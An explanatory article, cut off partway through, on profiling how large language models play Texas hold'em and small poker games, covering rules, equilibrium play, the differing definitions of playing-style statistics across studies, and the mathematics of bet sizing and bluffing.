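# Profiling how language models play poker: decision style, risk tolerance and aggressiveness

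## The game, the players and what a playing style is

Poker has long been used to test artificial intelligence because players must make repeated decisions with chips at stake and some information hidden. In recent years, researchers have also run poker games between large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of these experiments rank the models by chips won. A playing profile instead describes how a model plays, apart from how much it wins, using measures such as how often it raises and how much it bets.

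*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven models at one table for 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro folded more than five of every six hands before the first shared cards appeared. xAI's Grok 4 stayed in more often and made over three bets and raises for each call. Grok finished 3,705 chips ahead and Gemini 2,095 behind, but for both models the 95% interval runs from a clear loss to a clear gain, so another 1,000 hands could reverse the order. The two models differed much more clearly in playing style than in results. A profile of a model's style records how many hands it enters, how often it raises where it could have called, how large its bets are and how often it bluffs.

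### The rules of hold'em

Texas hold'em uses a standard 52-card deck. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up. A player's hand is the best five-card combination of those seven. Players bet in four rounds: before any shared cards are dealt (pre-flop), after the first three (the flop), after the fourth (the turn) and after the fifth (the river).

Before the cards are dealt, two players must put in chips. These forced bets are called the small blind and the big blind, and the big blind is usually twice the small blind. Without them, a player could wait for a pair of aces at no cost.

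A player who faces a bet can fold, giving up the hand and any claim to the pot; call, matching the bet; or raise, increasing it. With no bet to match, the player can check, which passes the turn without betting, or bet. In the no-limit game, the player chooses the size of a bet or raise, up to the whole stack. In the limit game, which much of the older computer research used, the rules fix the amounts. The hand ends when all players but one have folded, or when the remaining players compare cards at the showdown after the river. The first ending matters for the study of style because a player can win with the worst cards at the table if everybody else folds. A bet on weak cards in that hope is a bluff.

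The order of play rotates from hand to hand, and a seat's place in that order is its position. Acting late is an advantage because the player has already seen the others act. Position also changes what counts as sensible play. Singla and colleagues took reference figures for good play from published sources. By these figures, the first player to act at a seven-seat table should enter about 19% of hands, and the player on the dealer button, who acts last after the flop, about 45%. A model that enters a third of its hands may be playing too many when it acts first and too few when it is on the button.

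Stack depth is a player's chips divided by the big blind. With 100 big blinds, a player can raise, get called and still have most of the stack left for later rounds. With 10, a single raise may commit a third of the stack, and many decisions are between folding and betting everything. Stack depth varies between experiments. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a platform on which models play one another at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, resets both stacks to 100 big blinds before every hand. In Poker Arena, the blinds rise every five hands, so a player who still has the starting $1,000 goes from 100 big blinds to 10 within a twenty-hand session.

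Winnings are also measured in big blinds (bb), usually as bb/100, the number of big blinds won or lost per hundred hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran their poker tournament heads-up, meaning with only two players per game. GPT-5.2 came first of ten models, winning 46.6 bb/100, which at their blinds is slightly under one chip a hand. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9 bb/100. It would have lost less by folding every hand, at most 75 bb/100, because players in a heads-up game alternate between posting half a big blind and a whole one.

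### How a language model takes part

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs a program to connect it to the game. At each decision, the program describes the state of the hand in text and the model returns one action. The program checks that the action is legal, moves the chips and deals the cards.

In one hand from Poker Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 held two aces after a flop of ten, four and two. The prompt listed the cards, the blinds, a pot of $250, Claude's stack of $1,080, its position, the betting so far, some running statistics on the players, and two legal choices, to check or to bet at least $10. Claude returned a structured reply containing a few sentences of reasoning, the action "bet" and the amount, $130. Every such reply is recorded in a log, and profiling a model consists mostly of counting those entries.

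The model has only the text to work from, so mistakes in it can cause problems. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) prints a sample prompt for limit hold'em whose rules give each player one private card, but a few lines later the model is dealt both the two of clubs and the ten of hearts. A strong model can probably work out what the prompt means, but it still helps to read the prompt before interpreting a profile.

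Models sometimes return illegal actions. In Game Arena, a model gets one retry after an illegal action. If the retry is also illegal, the program checks for the model, or folds if there is a bet to match. Poker Arena's program first tries to recover the intended action from a garbled reply, and uses the same default if it can't. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this handling. Small models can do far worse. In *EpiAgent* (2026), agents that used a three-billion-parameter model with prompting alone broke the action rules in 23% to 55% of episodes of a simple card game. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate to below 0.1%.

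When the game replaces a garbled reply with a default check or fold, the log records an action the model didn't choose. A model that often garbles its replies will therefore look more cautious than it is. The distortion is slight at Poker Arena's rate of garbled replies, but the rates in EpiAgent would ruin the profile unless the experimenters mark the substituted actions and leave them out.

### Tight and loose, passive and aggressive

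The terms for describing a playing style come from human poker, where players have long sorted one another into four types along two axes. The first is how many hands a player enters, from few (tight) to many (loose). The second is how the player acts, from mostly checking and calling (passive) to mostly betting and raising (aggressive).

| | Passive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | nit | tight-aggressive (TAG) |
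| Loose | calling station | loose-aggressive (LAG); at the extreme, a maniac |

Online poker software measures these terms by keeping statistics on every opponent. Researchers adopted both the terms and the statistics when they began studying language models, and an early analysis from 2023 described ChatGPT as tight and GPT-4 as wild. The three standard statistics are the entry rate (VPIP), which is how often a player voluntarily puts money in the pot before the flop, not counting forced bets; the pre-flop raise rate (PFR); and the aggression factor (AF), which is the ratio of bets and raises to calls. In Poker Arena, the prompt includes all three statistics for every player at the table and an instruction to sort opponents into the four types.

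How many hands a player enters is separate from how aggressively it plays them. A calling station and a maniac both enter many hands, but the calling station loses money by paying off better hands, while the maniac loses it by betting into them. In Poker Arena, the loosest model was GPT-5.4, which entered 32% of hands, and the most aggressive was Grok 4. Kimi K2 was at the passive end of the aggression scale, where calls made up roughly two-thirds of its calls and aggressive actions combined.

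The line between tight and loose also depends on the number of players, because each additional opponent may hold a strong hand and because the blinds come round faster at a small table. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a table of six models where GPT-5-mini was the most active, entering 23.7% of hands, and DeepSeek-v3.2 was the tightest, entering 9.0%. The same two models also played heads-up in Game Arena, where GPT-5 mini entered 89.6% of hands and DeepSeek V3.2 entered 78.6%. The prompts and opponents differed as well, so the number of seats may not explain the whole gap, but it surely explains most of it. An entry rate is therefore of little use unless the table size is also given.

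The share of hands won is also a poor measure of success, because it depends on how many hands a player enters and leaves out the chips lost in the others. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six different models played together. GPT-5.4, the loosest, won 31% of the hands, while Gemini-3.1-Pro, the tightest, won 8%. Much of that gap arose because Gemini folded more often. When Gemini did win, its pots were also somewhat larger on average, at 163 chips against 130 for GPT-5.4.

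Any of the four styles becomes a weakness when a player follows it without exception. This is easiest to see in a small game such as Leduc poker, which Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built as a miniature of hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff*. It has a deck of six cards (two suits of three ranks), one private card for each player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. *SAGE* (2026) uses language models as opponents in this game and instructs them to play characters. The nit plays only Kings, folds everything else and never bluffs. The maniac always bets or raises. Both are easy to beat once an opponent has recognised them. When the nit bets, it must have a King, so a player with a weaker card can fold at once and lose very little. The maniac's bets give no information about its card, so a player with a King can raise with confidence and expect to profit.

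### Kuhn poker and equilibrium play

A good player must therefore bet some weak hands, but not all of them. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn calculated how many for a game small enough to solve by hand.

The deck has three cards, nowadays usually a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put in one chip and take one card. The first player can check or bet one chip. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check too, and the higher card takes the pot, or bet, and the first player then calls or folds. Some choices are obvious, since nobody should fold a King or call with a Jack. The interesting choices are when to bluff with the Jack and when to call with the Queen.

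Kuhn looked for an equilibrium, in which neither of the two players can gain by changing strategy alone. Poker players call an equilibrium strategy GTO, short for game-theoretic optimal. In Kuhn poker, this strategy must be mixed, meaning that it makes some choices at random with set probabilities, because an opponent can exploit a player who always plays a given card the same way.

A second player who holds the Queen and faces a bet will beat a Jack and lose to a King. Calling costs one chip and can win the three already in the pot, so the call breaks even if the bettor has the Jack one time in four. This is the case when the first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack. The second player then gains nothing by calling more or less often with the Queen. This determines the ratio of bluffs to strong bets, but not how often the first player bets overall.

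Kuhn's solution has the same freedom in it. Write *a* for the probability that the first player bets the Jack. Any value from 0 to 1/3 will do, as long as the rest of the strategy matches:

| First player's card | Opening action | After a check and a bet by the opponent | Average result in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability *a* | folds | −1 |
| Queen | always checks | calls with probability *a* + 1/3 | −1/3 |
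| King | bets with probability 3*a* | calls | +7/6 |

The more often the first player bets its Kings, the fewer Kings it holds when it checks, so the more often it must call with the Queen to stop the second player from bluffing freely. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. Apart from the obvious plays with the King, it bets the Jack one time in three after a check and calls with the Queen one time in three after a bet.

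The last column of the table assumes an opponent who plays that strategy. The first player is dealt each card a third of the time, so their average result is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3, a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The loss comes from having to act first and is the same for every value of *a*. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) checked the family at 40 points and found that no departure gained more than rounding error. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) states that the game has no other equilibria.

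Under these strategies, the first player opens the betting in 4*a*/3 of hands, or between 0% and 44%. A player at the low end only checks, calls and folds, while one at the high end always bets the King and bluffs with a third of Jacks. An observer would correctly call the former passive and the latter aggressive, but both play equally well, so a difference in aggressiveness need not be a difference in skill.

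The two styles earn the same as long as the second player avoids outright blunders. Against a player who blunders, which style earns more depends on the mistake. If the second player also calls bets with the Jack, as a calling station would, the first player who always bets the King wins 1/9 of a chip per hand, while the one who never opens still loses 1/18. If the second player instead calls correctly but bets every Queen after a check, the first player who never opens wins 1/9, while the one who always bets the King loses 1/18.

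Aggressiveness also has a limit, even here. A first player who bets the Jack as often as the King gives an opponent holding the Queen a very good call, which risks one chip to win three and wins half the time. A high betting rate can therefore be a legitimate choice or an error, depending on which cards the player bets.

The same freedom means that grading a model by its distance from a single equilibrium can be misleading. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to exploit weak play, needs a fixed equilibrium opponent for its tests and uses *a* = 1/3, the most aggressive member of the family. That works well for an opponent, but judging style against it would make a player at *a* = 0 look far too passive, even though that player cannot be exploited.

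Hold'em is much larger. Southey and colleagues put even the two-player limit game at around 10^18 states, so players rely on a program called a solver to compute an approximate equilibrium strategy. Cepheus, a program for that game that a University of Alberta group presented in 2015, plays so close to equilibrium that the best possible opponent would gain only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand. No-limit solvers usually have to simplify the game, for instance by allowing only a few bet sizes.

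Some differences between language models in hold'em are not harmless like those in Kuhn poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told all ten of their models to play GTO by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent, but the models still played very differently. When the player on the button raised, Grok 4 3-bet (re-raised the first raise) from the big blind 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so 6% of the time. Gemini also folded many hands that solvers routinely play, which looks more like a mistake than a difference in style.

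The solver is an even weaker guide at tables of three or more players. An equilibrium strategy protects a player against a single opponent, but a player who follows one against several opponents can still lose if the others deviate from equilibrium in ways that happen to hurt that player. Singla and colleagues treat their reference figures for the seven-seat table as indicative baselines, and no "GTO" figure for a full table can be treated as much more than that.

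## Counting how often a model enters, raises, calls and folds

Nearly every measure of how often a player does something divides the number of times the player took an action by the number of times they could have taken it. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides *Using PokerTracker for Poker Analysis* give this as the general rule for the percentages in tracking software. Actions taken are easy to count from a log, and published figures disagree mostly because they count opportunities differently.

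### From the log to the counts

Online poker sites keep a text record of every hand, listing the blinds, seats, stacks, each action in order, and any cards shown at the end. Li (2013) used such records in *Enhancing Poker Agents with Hand History Statistics* to compute dozens of statistics for 10,971 people, each with at least 500 hands played at tables of three to six. A model experiment's log contains the same information and can also include every player's private cards, even those of players who folded.

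To build a profile from a game log, an analyst replays each hand and writes one row for every decision. Each row lists the player, seat, betting round, number of raises so far in that round, chips needed to call, and action taken. These columns are enough to work out which actions were available. A player can check or bet when there is nothing to call, and otherwise can fold, call or, with enough chips left, raise.

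Some action labels need correcting before counting. Rong and colleagues let their models answer only "fold", "call" or "raise", and "call" meant a check when there was no bet left to match. A script that counts these answers as written will therefore count every check as a call. Poker Arena has a separate label for going all-in, which may be a bet, a call or a raise depending on the amount and the action before it.

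The log is also a safer source than the running statistics that some programs keep for the players. In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) ran 15,000 hands of heads-up play between six models. GPT-5 had an entry rate of 89% and a pre-flop raise rate of 35% in the logs, but 66% and 45% in the profiles its opponents used. Ohanian suggests that the figures differ because opponents don't observe every hand. But in a two-player match the opponent takes part in every hand, so a different definition or a fault in the tracker seems at least as likely.

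### Entering and raising before the flop

Entry rate (VPIP) = hands in which the player called or raised before the flop ÷ (hands dealt − walks)

A walk is a hand in which everybody else folds and the big blind wins without acting. Li subtracts walks from the total number of hands because the player had no decision to make, while Rong and colleagues divide by all hands. If a model enters 24 of 100 hands at a six-handed table and two of the 100 were walks, its entry rate is 24% with walks included and 24.5% without them. The difference is larger heads-up. If the opponent folds a fifth of the time on the button, a tenth of all hands are walks, and a player who enters 72 of 100 hands has an entry rate of 72% with walks included and 80% without them.

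Free checks cause a similar problem. When nobody raises, the big blind can check and see the flop for no extra money. PokerTraining's *Poker Statistics* leaves these hands out of the entry rate because the bet was compulsory. The tool described in *players indicators* counts them as limps, which normally means calling the big blind instead of raising. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), which ranks 17 models at ten-seat tables, describes "hands played" as the share of hands a model doesn't fold before the flop. Taken literally, that includes free checks and walks. This adds at most ten percentage points at ten seats, because a player is the big blind once in ten hands, but it could add up to fifty heads-up.

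Pre-flop raise rate (PFR) = hands in which the player raised before the flop ÷ hands dealt

If the example model raises before the flop in 15 of its 100 hands, its preflop raise rate is 15%. A hand with several raises counts once. The raise rate can't exceed the entry rate, and the difference, here 9 points, is the share of hands that the player entered only by calling. This subtraction is exact only if both rates have the same denominator. Li's formulas exclude walks from the denominator of the entry rate but not from that of the raise rate.

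A wide gap between how often a player enters pots and how often it raises before the flop means that it often pays to see a flop without trying to win the pot immediately. At a six-handed table this is usually a weakness. Poker Trainer's *Postflop fundamentals for beginners*, for instance, has the first player raise 17.5% of hands and fold the rest. Heads-up, the small blind sits on the button, and Better Poker's *Heads-Up Preflop* treats calling from that seat as a legitimate option, so a gap there is weaker evidence of passive play.

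Li prefers to divide the raising rate by the entry rate. The example model gets 15/24, or 63%, compared with medians of 70% for the winning players in Li's data and 47% for the losing ones. The ratio can't replace the two rates because it doesn't show how high they are. A player who enters 80% of hands and raises 40% has the same ratio as one who enters 20% and raises 10%.

3-bet rate = times the player re-raised the first raise ÷ times the player faced one raise and could re-raise

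If the model played 100 hands, faced a single raise in 40 of them and re-raised three times, its 3-bet rate is 7.5%. Dividing by all 100 hands would give 3%, which depends as much on how often the opponents raise as on the model. A player who re-raises only with a pair of queens or better, or with ace-king, does so 2.6% of the time. The median in Li's data was 5.4%. If a player's rate is very low, opponents can safely fold to the re-raise. A rate far above the median means the player is re-raising with weaker cards, either to bluff or because they misjudge them.

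### One log, six figures for aggression

After the flop, the same model makes 18 bets, 6 raises, 12 calls, 20 checks and 9 folds.

Aggression factor (AF) = (bets + raises) ÷ calls

This gives 24/12, or 2.0. BlackRain79's *What is a Good AF in Poker?* (2019) quotes PokerTracker, a widely used tracking program whose definition counts only actions after the flop. Hwang's *Aggression Frequency vs. Aggression Factor* (2011) uses the same ratio for all betting rounds.

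Li found that players also use a second formula under the same name, with percentages instead of counts. The model bet 18 of the 38 times it could (47%). It faced a bet or raise 27 times, raising 22% of the time and calling 44%. The second formula adds the bet and raise percentages and divides by the call percentage, which gives 1.57.

Other measures differ in whether they count checks and folds. Ohanian defines the aggression factor as the ratio of bets and raises to calls and checks. Vals AI reports bets and raises as a share of all actions except folds. Hwang recommends aggression frequency (AFq), which counts folds but not checks, arguing that a check may be weakness or a trap. The tool in *players indicators* uses Hwang's formula but includes the pre-flop round, where the example model raised 15 times, called 9 times and folded 76 times.

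| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression factor, PokerTracker | 24 / 12 | 2.0 |
| Aggression factor from percentages, Li | (47% + 22%) / 44% | 1.57 |
| Aggression factor with checks, Ohanian | 24 / (12 + 20) | 0.75 |
| Aggressive share, checks in and folds out, Vals AI | 24 / (24 + 12 + 20) | 43% |
| Aggression frequency, folds in and checks out, Hwang | 24 / (24 + 12 + 9) | 53% |
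| The same over all four rounds, *players indicators* | (24 + 15) / (45 + 100) | 27% |

These differences can change how a model is classified. The model is passive on Ohanian's scale, where passive means anything under 1. It is unremarkable by the standard ratio, since most players, according to Li, call a factor passive below about 1.0 to 1.5 and aggressive above about 3 to 3.5. The percentages are just as easy to confuse. The average aggression frequency after the flop was about 50% in Li's data. Comparing that with Vals AI's 43% would make the model seem less aggressive than people, but its comparable figure is 53%. Published aggression figures can be compared only if both sources state how they treat checks, folds and the pre-flop round.

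Another weakness of the standard ratio is that it has no upper limit. With 24 bets and raises, 12 calls give a factor of 2, three calls give 8 and one call gives 24, while with no calls the factor is undefined. Poker Skill's *Aggression Factor* warns that a tiny sample can therefore produce extreme figures. Averaging the factor across sessions can also mislead. A player with a factor of 0.5 in one session and 2.0 in the next averages 1.25, which looks aggressive. But if both sessions had the same total number of bets, raises and calls, the player bet or raised exactly as often as they called.

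The aggression factor (AF) is easier to interpret as the share of bets and raises among all bets, raises and calls, which is AF ÷ (1 + AF). The highest factor that Singla and colleagues report, 3.34 for Grok 4, converts to 77%, and the lowest, 0.69 for Kimi K2, converts to 41%. They describe Kimi K2's factor as roughly two calls for every aggressive action, but 0.69 means about 1.4 calls, so calls made up 59% of the total rather than the two-thirds their description implies.

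Players with opposite styles can have the same aggression factor, even when it is calculated correctly. Hwang notes that a factor of 3 could belong to either a maniac or a nit, because the ratio leaves out checks and folds. Suppose the maniac makes 30 bets and raises, 10 calls and no folds, while the nit makes 6 bets, 2 calls and 32 folds. Both have a factor of 3, but their aggression frequencies are 75% and 15%.

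The meaning of the aggression factor also depends on the entry rate. Li compares a player who enters 15% of hands with one who enters 70%. The first mostly holds strong cards after the flop, so a factor of 2.5 is natural, while the second mostly holds weak ones and may have to bet them often to reach even 1.0. Poker players therefore usually write the three figures together as entry rate/raise rate/aggression factor, which makes the example model a 24/15/2.0.

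### Folding to pressure and reaching the showdown

Fold-to-raise rate = folds when facing a raise ÷ times facing a raise

A high value means opponents can profit by bluffing. A pot-sized bet with worthless cards breaks even if the other player folds half the time. When the value is low, bluffs fail more often, but bets with strong hands get called more often. The example log doesn't separate bets from raises, so it gives only the rate of folding to either, which is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

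An overall fold rate combines very different situations. In Li's data, the median player folded 68% of the time to a steal (a first raise from a late seat or the small blind, aimed at winning the blinds), 70% to a re-raise, and 49% to a continuation bet (a flop bet by the player who raised before the flop). A model that faces many steals will therefore look more timid than one that faces many flop bets, even if both would respond identically in each situation. Definitions of folding to a re-raise also differ. Li counts every such fold, including those by players who had not yet put in a chip, while the tool in *players indicators* counts only folds by players who had already raised.

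Showdown rate (WTSD) = hands that reached the showdown ÷ hands in which the player saw the flop

Showdown win rate (W$SD) = showdowns in which the player won money ÷ showdowns reached

Suppose the example model saw 20 flops. It folded 9 of those hands, won 5 when its opponents folded, and took 6 to the showdown, where it won 3. Its showdown rate is 30% and its showdown win rate is 50%. Ohanian instead divides showdowns by all hands, which would give a showdown rate of 6%.

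A high showdown rate usually means that a player calls too readily, and a low one that they fold too often. The share of showdowns won helps show whether the calls were good. A player who reaches many showdowns and loses most of them is calling when opponents hold better hands, while one who reaches few and wins nearly all of them is probably folding some hands that would have won. Among Li's players, winners and losers reached the showdown about equally often, with medians of 28% and 29%, but the winners won 55% of their showdowns and the losers 49%.

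### Which hands, and from which seat

An entry rate measures how many hands a player chose to play but not which ones, so it can't distinguish a selective player from an absurd one. Li's sample range for a 15% entry rate consists of pairs of sevens or better, the better aces and kings, and a few other high cards. A player who entered with every hand containing a two, and no others, would have the same rate.

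A range chart can. It is a grid of 13 rows and 13 columns, one for each rank from ace to two, and its 169 cells cover every kind of starting hand. Pairs run down the diagonal. Hands of one suit (marked "s") lie above it and hands of two suits ("o", for offsuit) lie below. This is the top left corner for Li's 15% range, with a dash for each hand the player folds:

| | A | K | Q | J | T | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
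| **A** | AA | AKs | AQs | AJs | ATs | A9s |
| **K** | AKo | KK | KQs | KJs | KTs | K9s |
| **Q** | AQo | KQo | QQ | QJs | QTs | – |
| **J** | AJo | KJo | QJo | JJ | JTs | – |
| **T** | ATo | KTo | – | – | TT | – |
| **9** | – | – | – | – | – | 99 |

The cells cover different numbers of card combinations. Of the 1,326 possible two-card combinations, 6 make a given pair, 4 a given suited hand and 12 a given offsuit hand. Li's range covers 200 of them, which gives the 15%. To draw a model's chart, an analyst takes the private cards from the log and fills each cell with the share of times the model entered when it held that hand. Short experiments have to group neighbouring cells, because in 1,000 hands a player receives a particular offsuit hand about nine times and a particular suited one about three times.

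The second remedy is to compute each rate separately for each seat. The tracking program Hand2Note gives the example of an opponent who raises 15% of hands overall but opens with a raise 41% of the time from the cutoff, the seat just before the button. The overall figure suggests that the opponent raises with strong cards, but the cutoff figure suggests that many of the raises from that seat are with weak ones. Li treats a rate that stays the same in every seat as a sign that the player ignores position.

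Singla and colleagues turn this into a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score is the rank correlation between seat order and entry rate, with negative values set to zero. The other half measures how close the entry rates are to their reference figures, and falls to zero when the average gap reaches 30 percentage points. A model that enters equally often from every seat scores zero on the first half.

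Rates by seat also provide a check on the overall rate, which must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Singla and colleagues report an overall entry rate of 14.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their rates by seat for the model run from 26% in the first seat to 71% in the big blind. Either the two sets of figures use different definitions, or one of them contains a mistake.

A seat's entry rate also differs from its opening rate, which covers only the hands in which everyone before that seat has folded. QuintAce's *Verified Theory · Book 3*, a collection of solver results, gives opening rates for a six-handed table, with 43.3% on the button. By the same figures, the three players who act before the button all fold only 46% of the time, so the button opens about 20% of all its hands. If it also enters 15% of the pots that somebody has already raised, its total entry rate is about 28%.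 Singla and colleagues use 45% as their reference for the button. This is so close to the opening rate that it probably describes unopened pots, in which case a model that plays the button well would have a total entry rate below 45%.

### What counts as loose

In an early thesis on computer poker, Papp (1998), in *Playing Style*, defined a tight player as one who plays fewer hands than the norm. These are typical values for tables of different sizes:

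| Table | Measure | Typical value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine seats | Entry rate, good players | 15–27% | PokerTraining |
| Six seats, first to act | Opening rate, solver | 17.2% | QuintAce |
| Six seats, second to act | Opening rate, solver | 22.9% | QuintAce |
| Six seats, cutoff | Opening rate, solver | 28.1% | QuintAce |
| Six seats, button | Opening rate, solver | 43.3% | QuintAce |
| Three to six seats | Entry rate, winning players | 23–35%, median 27% | Li |
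| Three to six seats | Pre-flop raise rate, winning players | 15–21%, median 18% | Li |
| Three to six seats | Aggression factor, winning players | 2.0–3.2, median 2.6 | Li |
| Heads-up | Opening rate on the button | 70–85% | Better Poker |
| Heads-up | Entry rate, both seats | 60–85% | Li |

The solver figures assume stacks of 100 big blinds and no antes, which are small forced bets from every player. They change a lot under other conditions. With an ante of one big blind, the button's opening rate rises from 43.3% to 79.4%. Poker Skill's *GTO poker charts* likewise notes that charts hold only for the table size, stack depth and raise sizes they were calculated for. Under the standard conditions the figures look dependable, since Poker Trainer gives nearly the same rates, 17.5% for the first seat and 41.8% for the button.

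Li's ranges cover the middle half of the winning players in games with blinds of $1 and $2 in 2009 and 2010. Li counts as a winner anyone who finished clearly ahead over as few as 500 hands, so luck must have put some players in the wrong group. Winners and losers also overlap a great deal. The middle half of the losers entered between 26% and 46% of hands, so an entry rate of 30% is ordinary for either group. Card Player's *What Scientists Have Learned From Studying Poker Players* describes an analysis of 27 million six-handed hands in which tight-aggressive players won the most and loose-passive players lost the most, but this pattern across many players is a poor guide to any one of them.

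The heads-up values have weaker support, since the opening rate comes from a teaching site and Li gives the entry rate only as a common range, but they are consistent with each other. If the button raises 70% to 85% of hands and the big blind continues against 70% to 75% of those raises, as Better Poker's advice implies, the entry rate over both seats is 60% to 74% of all hands, or 70% to 80% excluding walks. Ohanian gives a lower range for professionals, 40% to 60%, and on that basis calls all six models extremely loose. By the higher values, the two tightest models, at 57%, were if anything slightly tight.

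With six seats, the example model's 24/15/2.0 is normal, though close to the tight and passive ends of the winners' ranges. With nine seats, its entry rate is towards the loose end of normal. Heads-up, a model that entered only 24% of hands would give up its blinds so often that almost any opponent could beat it by raising every time.

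## Measuring bet sizes and bluffs

The rates in the previous section count a bet of ten chips the same as a bet of a thousand, so a profile also has to record bet sizes. A $50 bet is large in a $50 pot but small in a $500 pot, so analysts divide the bet by the pot as it stood just before the bet. This also makes bets comparable across tables with different blinds. In the Poker Arena example, Claude Opus 4.6 bet $130 with two aces into a $250 pot, which is 52% of the pot.

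### The price of a bet

The fraction also sets two prices, one for the bettor and one for the caller. Write *P* for the pot before the bet and *b* for the bet. A player who bets a hopeless hand wins *P* if the opponent folds and loses *b* if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability *f*, the average result is *fP* − (1 − *f*)*b*, which is zero when

*f* = *b* / (*P* + *b*)

The caller risks *b* to win the pot and the bet together. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if all the remaining cards were dealt. With equity *e*, a call earns *e*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *e*)*b* on average, ignoring any later betting, and this is zero when

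*e* = *b* / (*P* + 2*b*)

*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) gives the example of a $10 bet into a $30 pot. The caller wins $40 or loses $10, so they need to win more than one time in five to profit.

| Bet | Folds a hopeless bluff needs | Equity a caller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 33% | 25% |
| The pot | 50% | 33% |
| Twice the pot | 67% | 40% |

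The price of calling also determines how often a balanced player bluffs. In Kuhn poker, where the only bet is half the pot, a quarter of the first player's equilibrium bets are bluffs. Ganzfried and Chiswick solve a small game where the only bet is the size of the pot. The first player is equally likely to hold the best card or the worst, and the second player always holds a middling one. At equilibrium, the first player always bets the best card and bets the worst half the time, so a third of the bets are bluffs.

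The share of bluffs therefore rises with bet size. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) derives the same proportion, *s*/(1 + 2*s*), for a bet of *s* pots. In the conclusion, Spears writes that larger bluffs require fewer bluffing combinations to stay balanced. This is misleading at best, because the number of bluffs per strong bet increases with bet size.

A bluff of *b* into a pot of *P* breaks even when the opponent folds *b*/(*P* + *b*) of the time. The opponent therefore has to continue with the remaining *P*/(*P* + *b*), known as the minimum defence frequency, to stop bluffs from making money with hands that can't win if called. Against a pot-sized bet, this frequency is 50%. A model that continues less often than this isn't always making an error. When Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 small games with random card distributions, the equilibrium calling rate fell as the bettor's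 cards became stronger relative to the caller's. Their simplified rule subtracts half of the bettor's equity from the minimum defence frequency and adds a quarter. If the bettor's range has 70% equity, the caller should continue against a pot-sized bet about 40% of the time, so a model that folds 60% of the time there may be playing well.

### What a size gives away

Suppose a model bets the whole pot with strong hands and a third of the pot with weak ones. An opponent who notices can fold to the large bets and raise the small ones, so the strong hands earn little and the bluffs fail. Players in other games are also exploitable if they choose actions purely from their own cards. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested language models at Liar's Poker, where players bid on how often a digit appears across all players' hidden numbers. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 chose their bids deterministically, using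 probability calculations that generally assumed no bluffing. An opponent who understands such a rule can infer the hand from the bid.

Sizes may still follow hand strength if some weak hands use the same sizes. Spears describes a model of poker in which each player receives a number between 0 and 1, the higher number wins, and one player may bet any amount. In the equilibrium the paper presents, exactly two hands make each size of bet, one strong and one weak. These values follow from its formulas:

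| Bet | Strong hand that bets this much | Weak hand that bets this much | Hands that call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 0.81 | 0.11 | best 57% |
| The pot | 0.89 | 0.07 | best 43% |
| Twice the pot | 0.95 | 0.04 | best 29% |

An opponent who sees a pot-sized bet knows that the hand is either 0.89 or 0.07. Knowing this doesn't help, because the weak hand turns up one time in three and the call breaks even. The calling rates are slightly below the minimum defence frequency because the weak hands in this game can sometimes win without betting, and the best of them would win one pot in seven by checking.

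An analyst can test whether a model's bet sizes reveal its hand strength by grouping its bets by size and using the private cards in the log to calculate the share of weak hands in each group. A model with hardly any weak hands among its large bets and many among its small ones is easy to read. The shares of 25%, 33% and 40% are proper targets only on the river, because weak hands can still improve on the flop and turn, so a balanced player can bet more of them there.

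Some experiments also restrict bet sizes. *PokerSkill* (2026), a prompting system for heads-up hold'em, tells the model to follow computed "attack" and "defense" budgets instead of choosing its own sizes. A profile of that agent's bet sizes would reflect the budgets at least as much as the model.

### Poker Arena's bet-sizing score

The simplest way to summarize a model's bet sizes is to average them. Vals AI reports each model's average post-flop bet relative to the pot, and finds one of the largest for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on. But an average doesn't show how much bet sizes vary. A player who always bets the pot has the same average as one who alternates between 25% and 175% of it. A few extreme bets can also dominate the average. If a player makes nine half-pot bets and one all-in bet of ten times the pot, the average is 145% of the pot, even though the player never bet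 that amount.

Singla and colleagues compare the whole distribution instead. They sort bets into five types: continuation bets, value bets (made with a strong hand in the hope of a call), 3-bets, 4-bets (re-raises of a 3-bet) and overbets, which exceed the pot. For each type, they count the share of bets in seven size buckets and compare it with reference shares from published solver results. These are the references for two of the types, with the observed shares from their worked example:

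| Size, % of pot | Reference, value bets | Reference, continuation bets | Observed, continuation bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25–40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 40–60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60–80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 80–110 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 110–150 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Over 150 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Score for one type = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between observed and reference shares)

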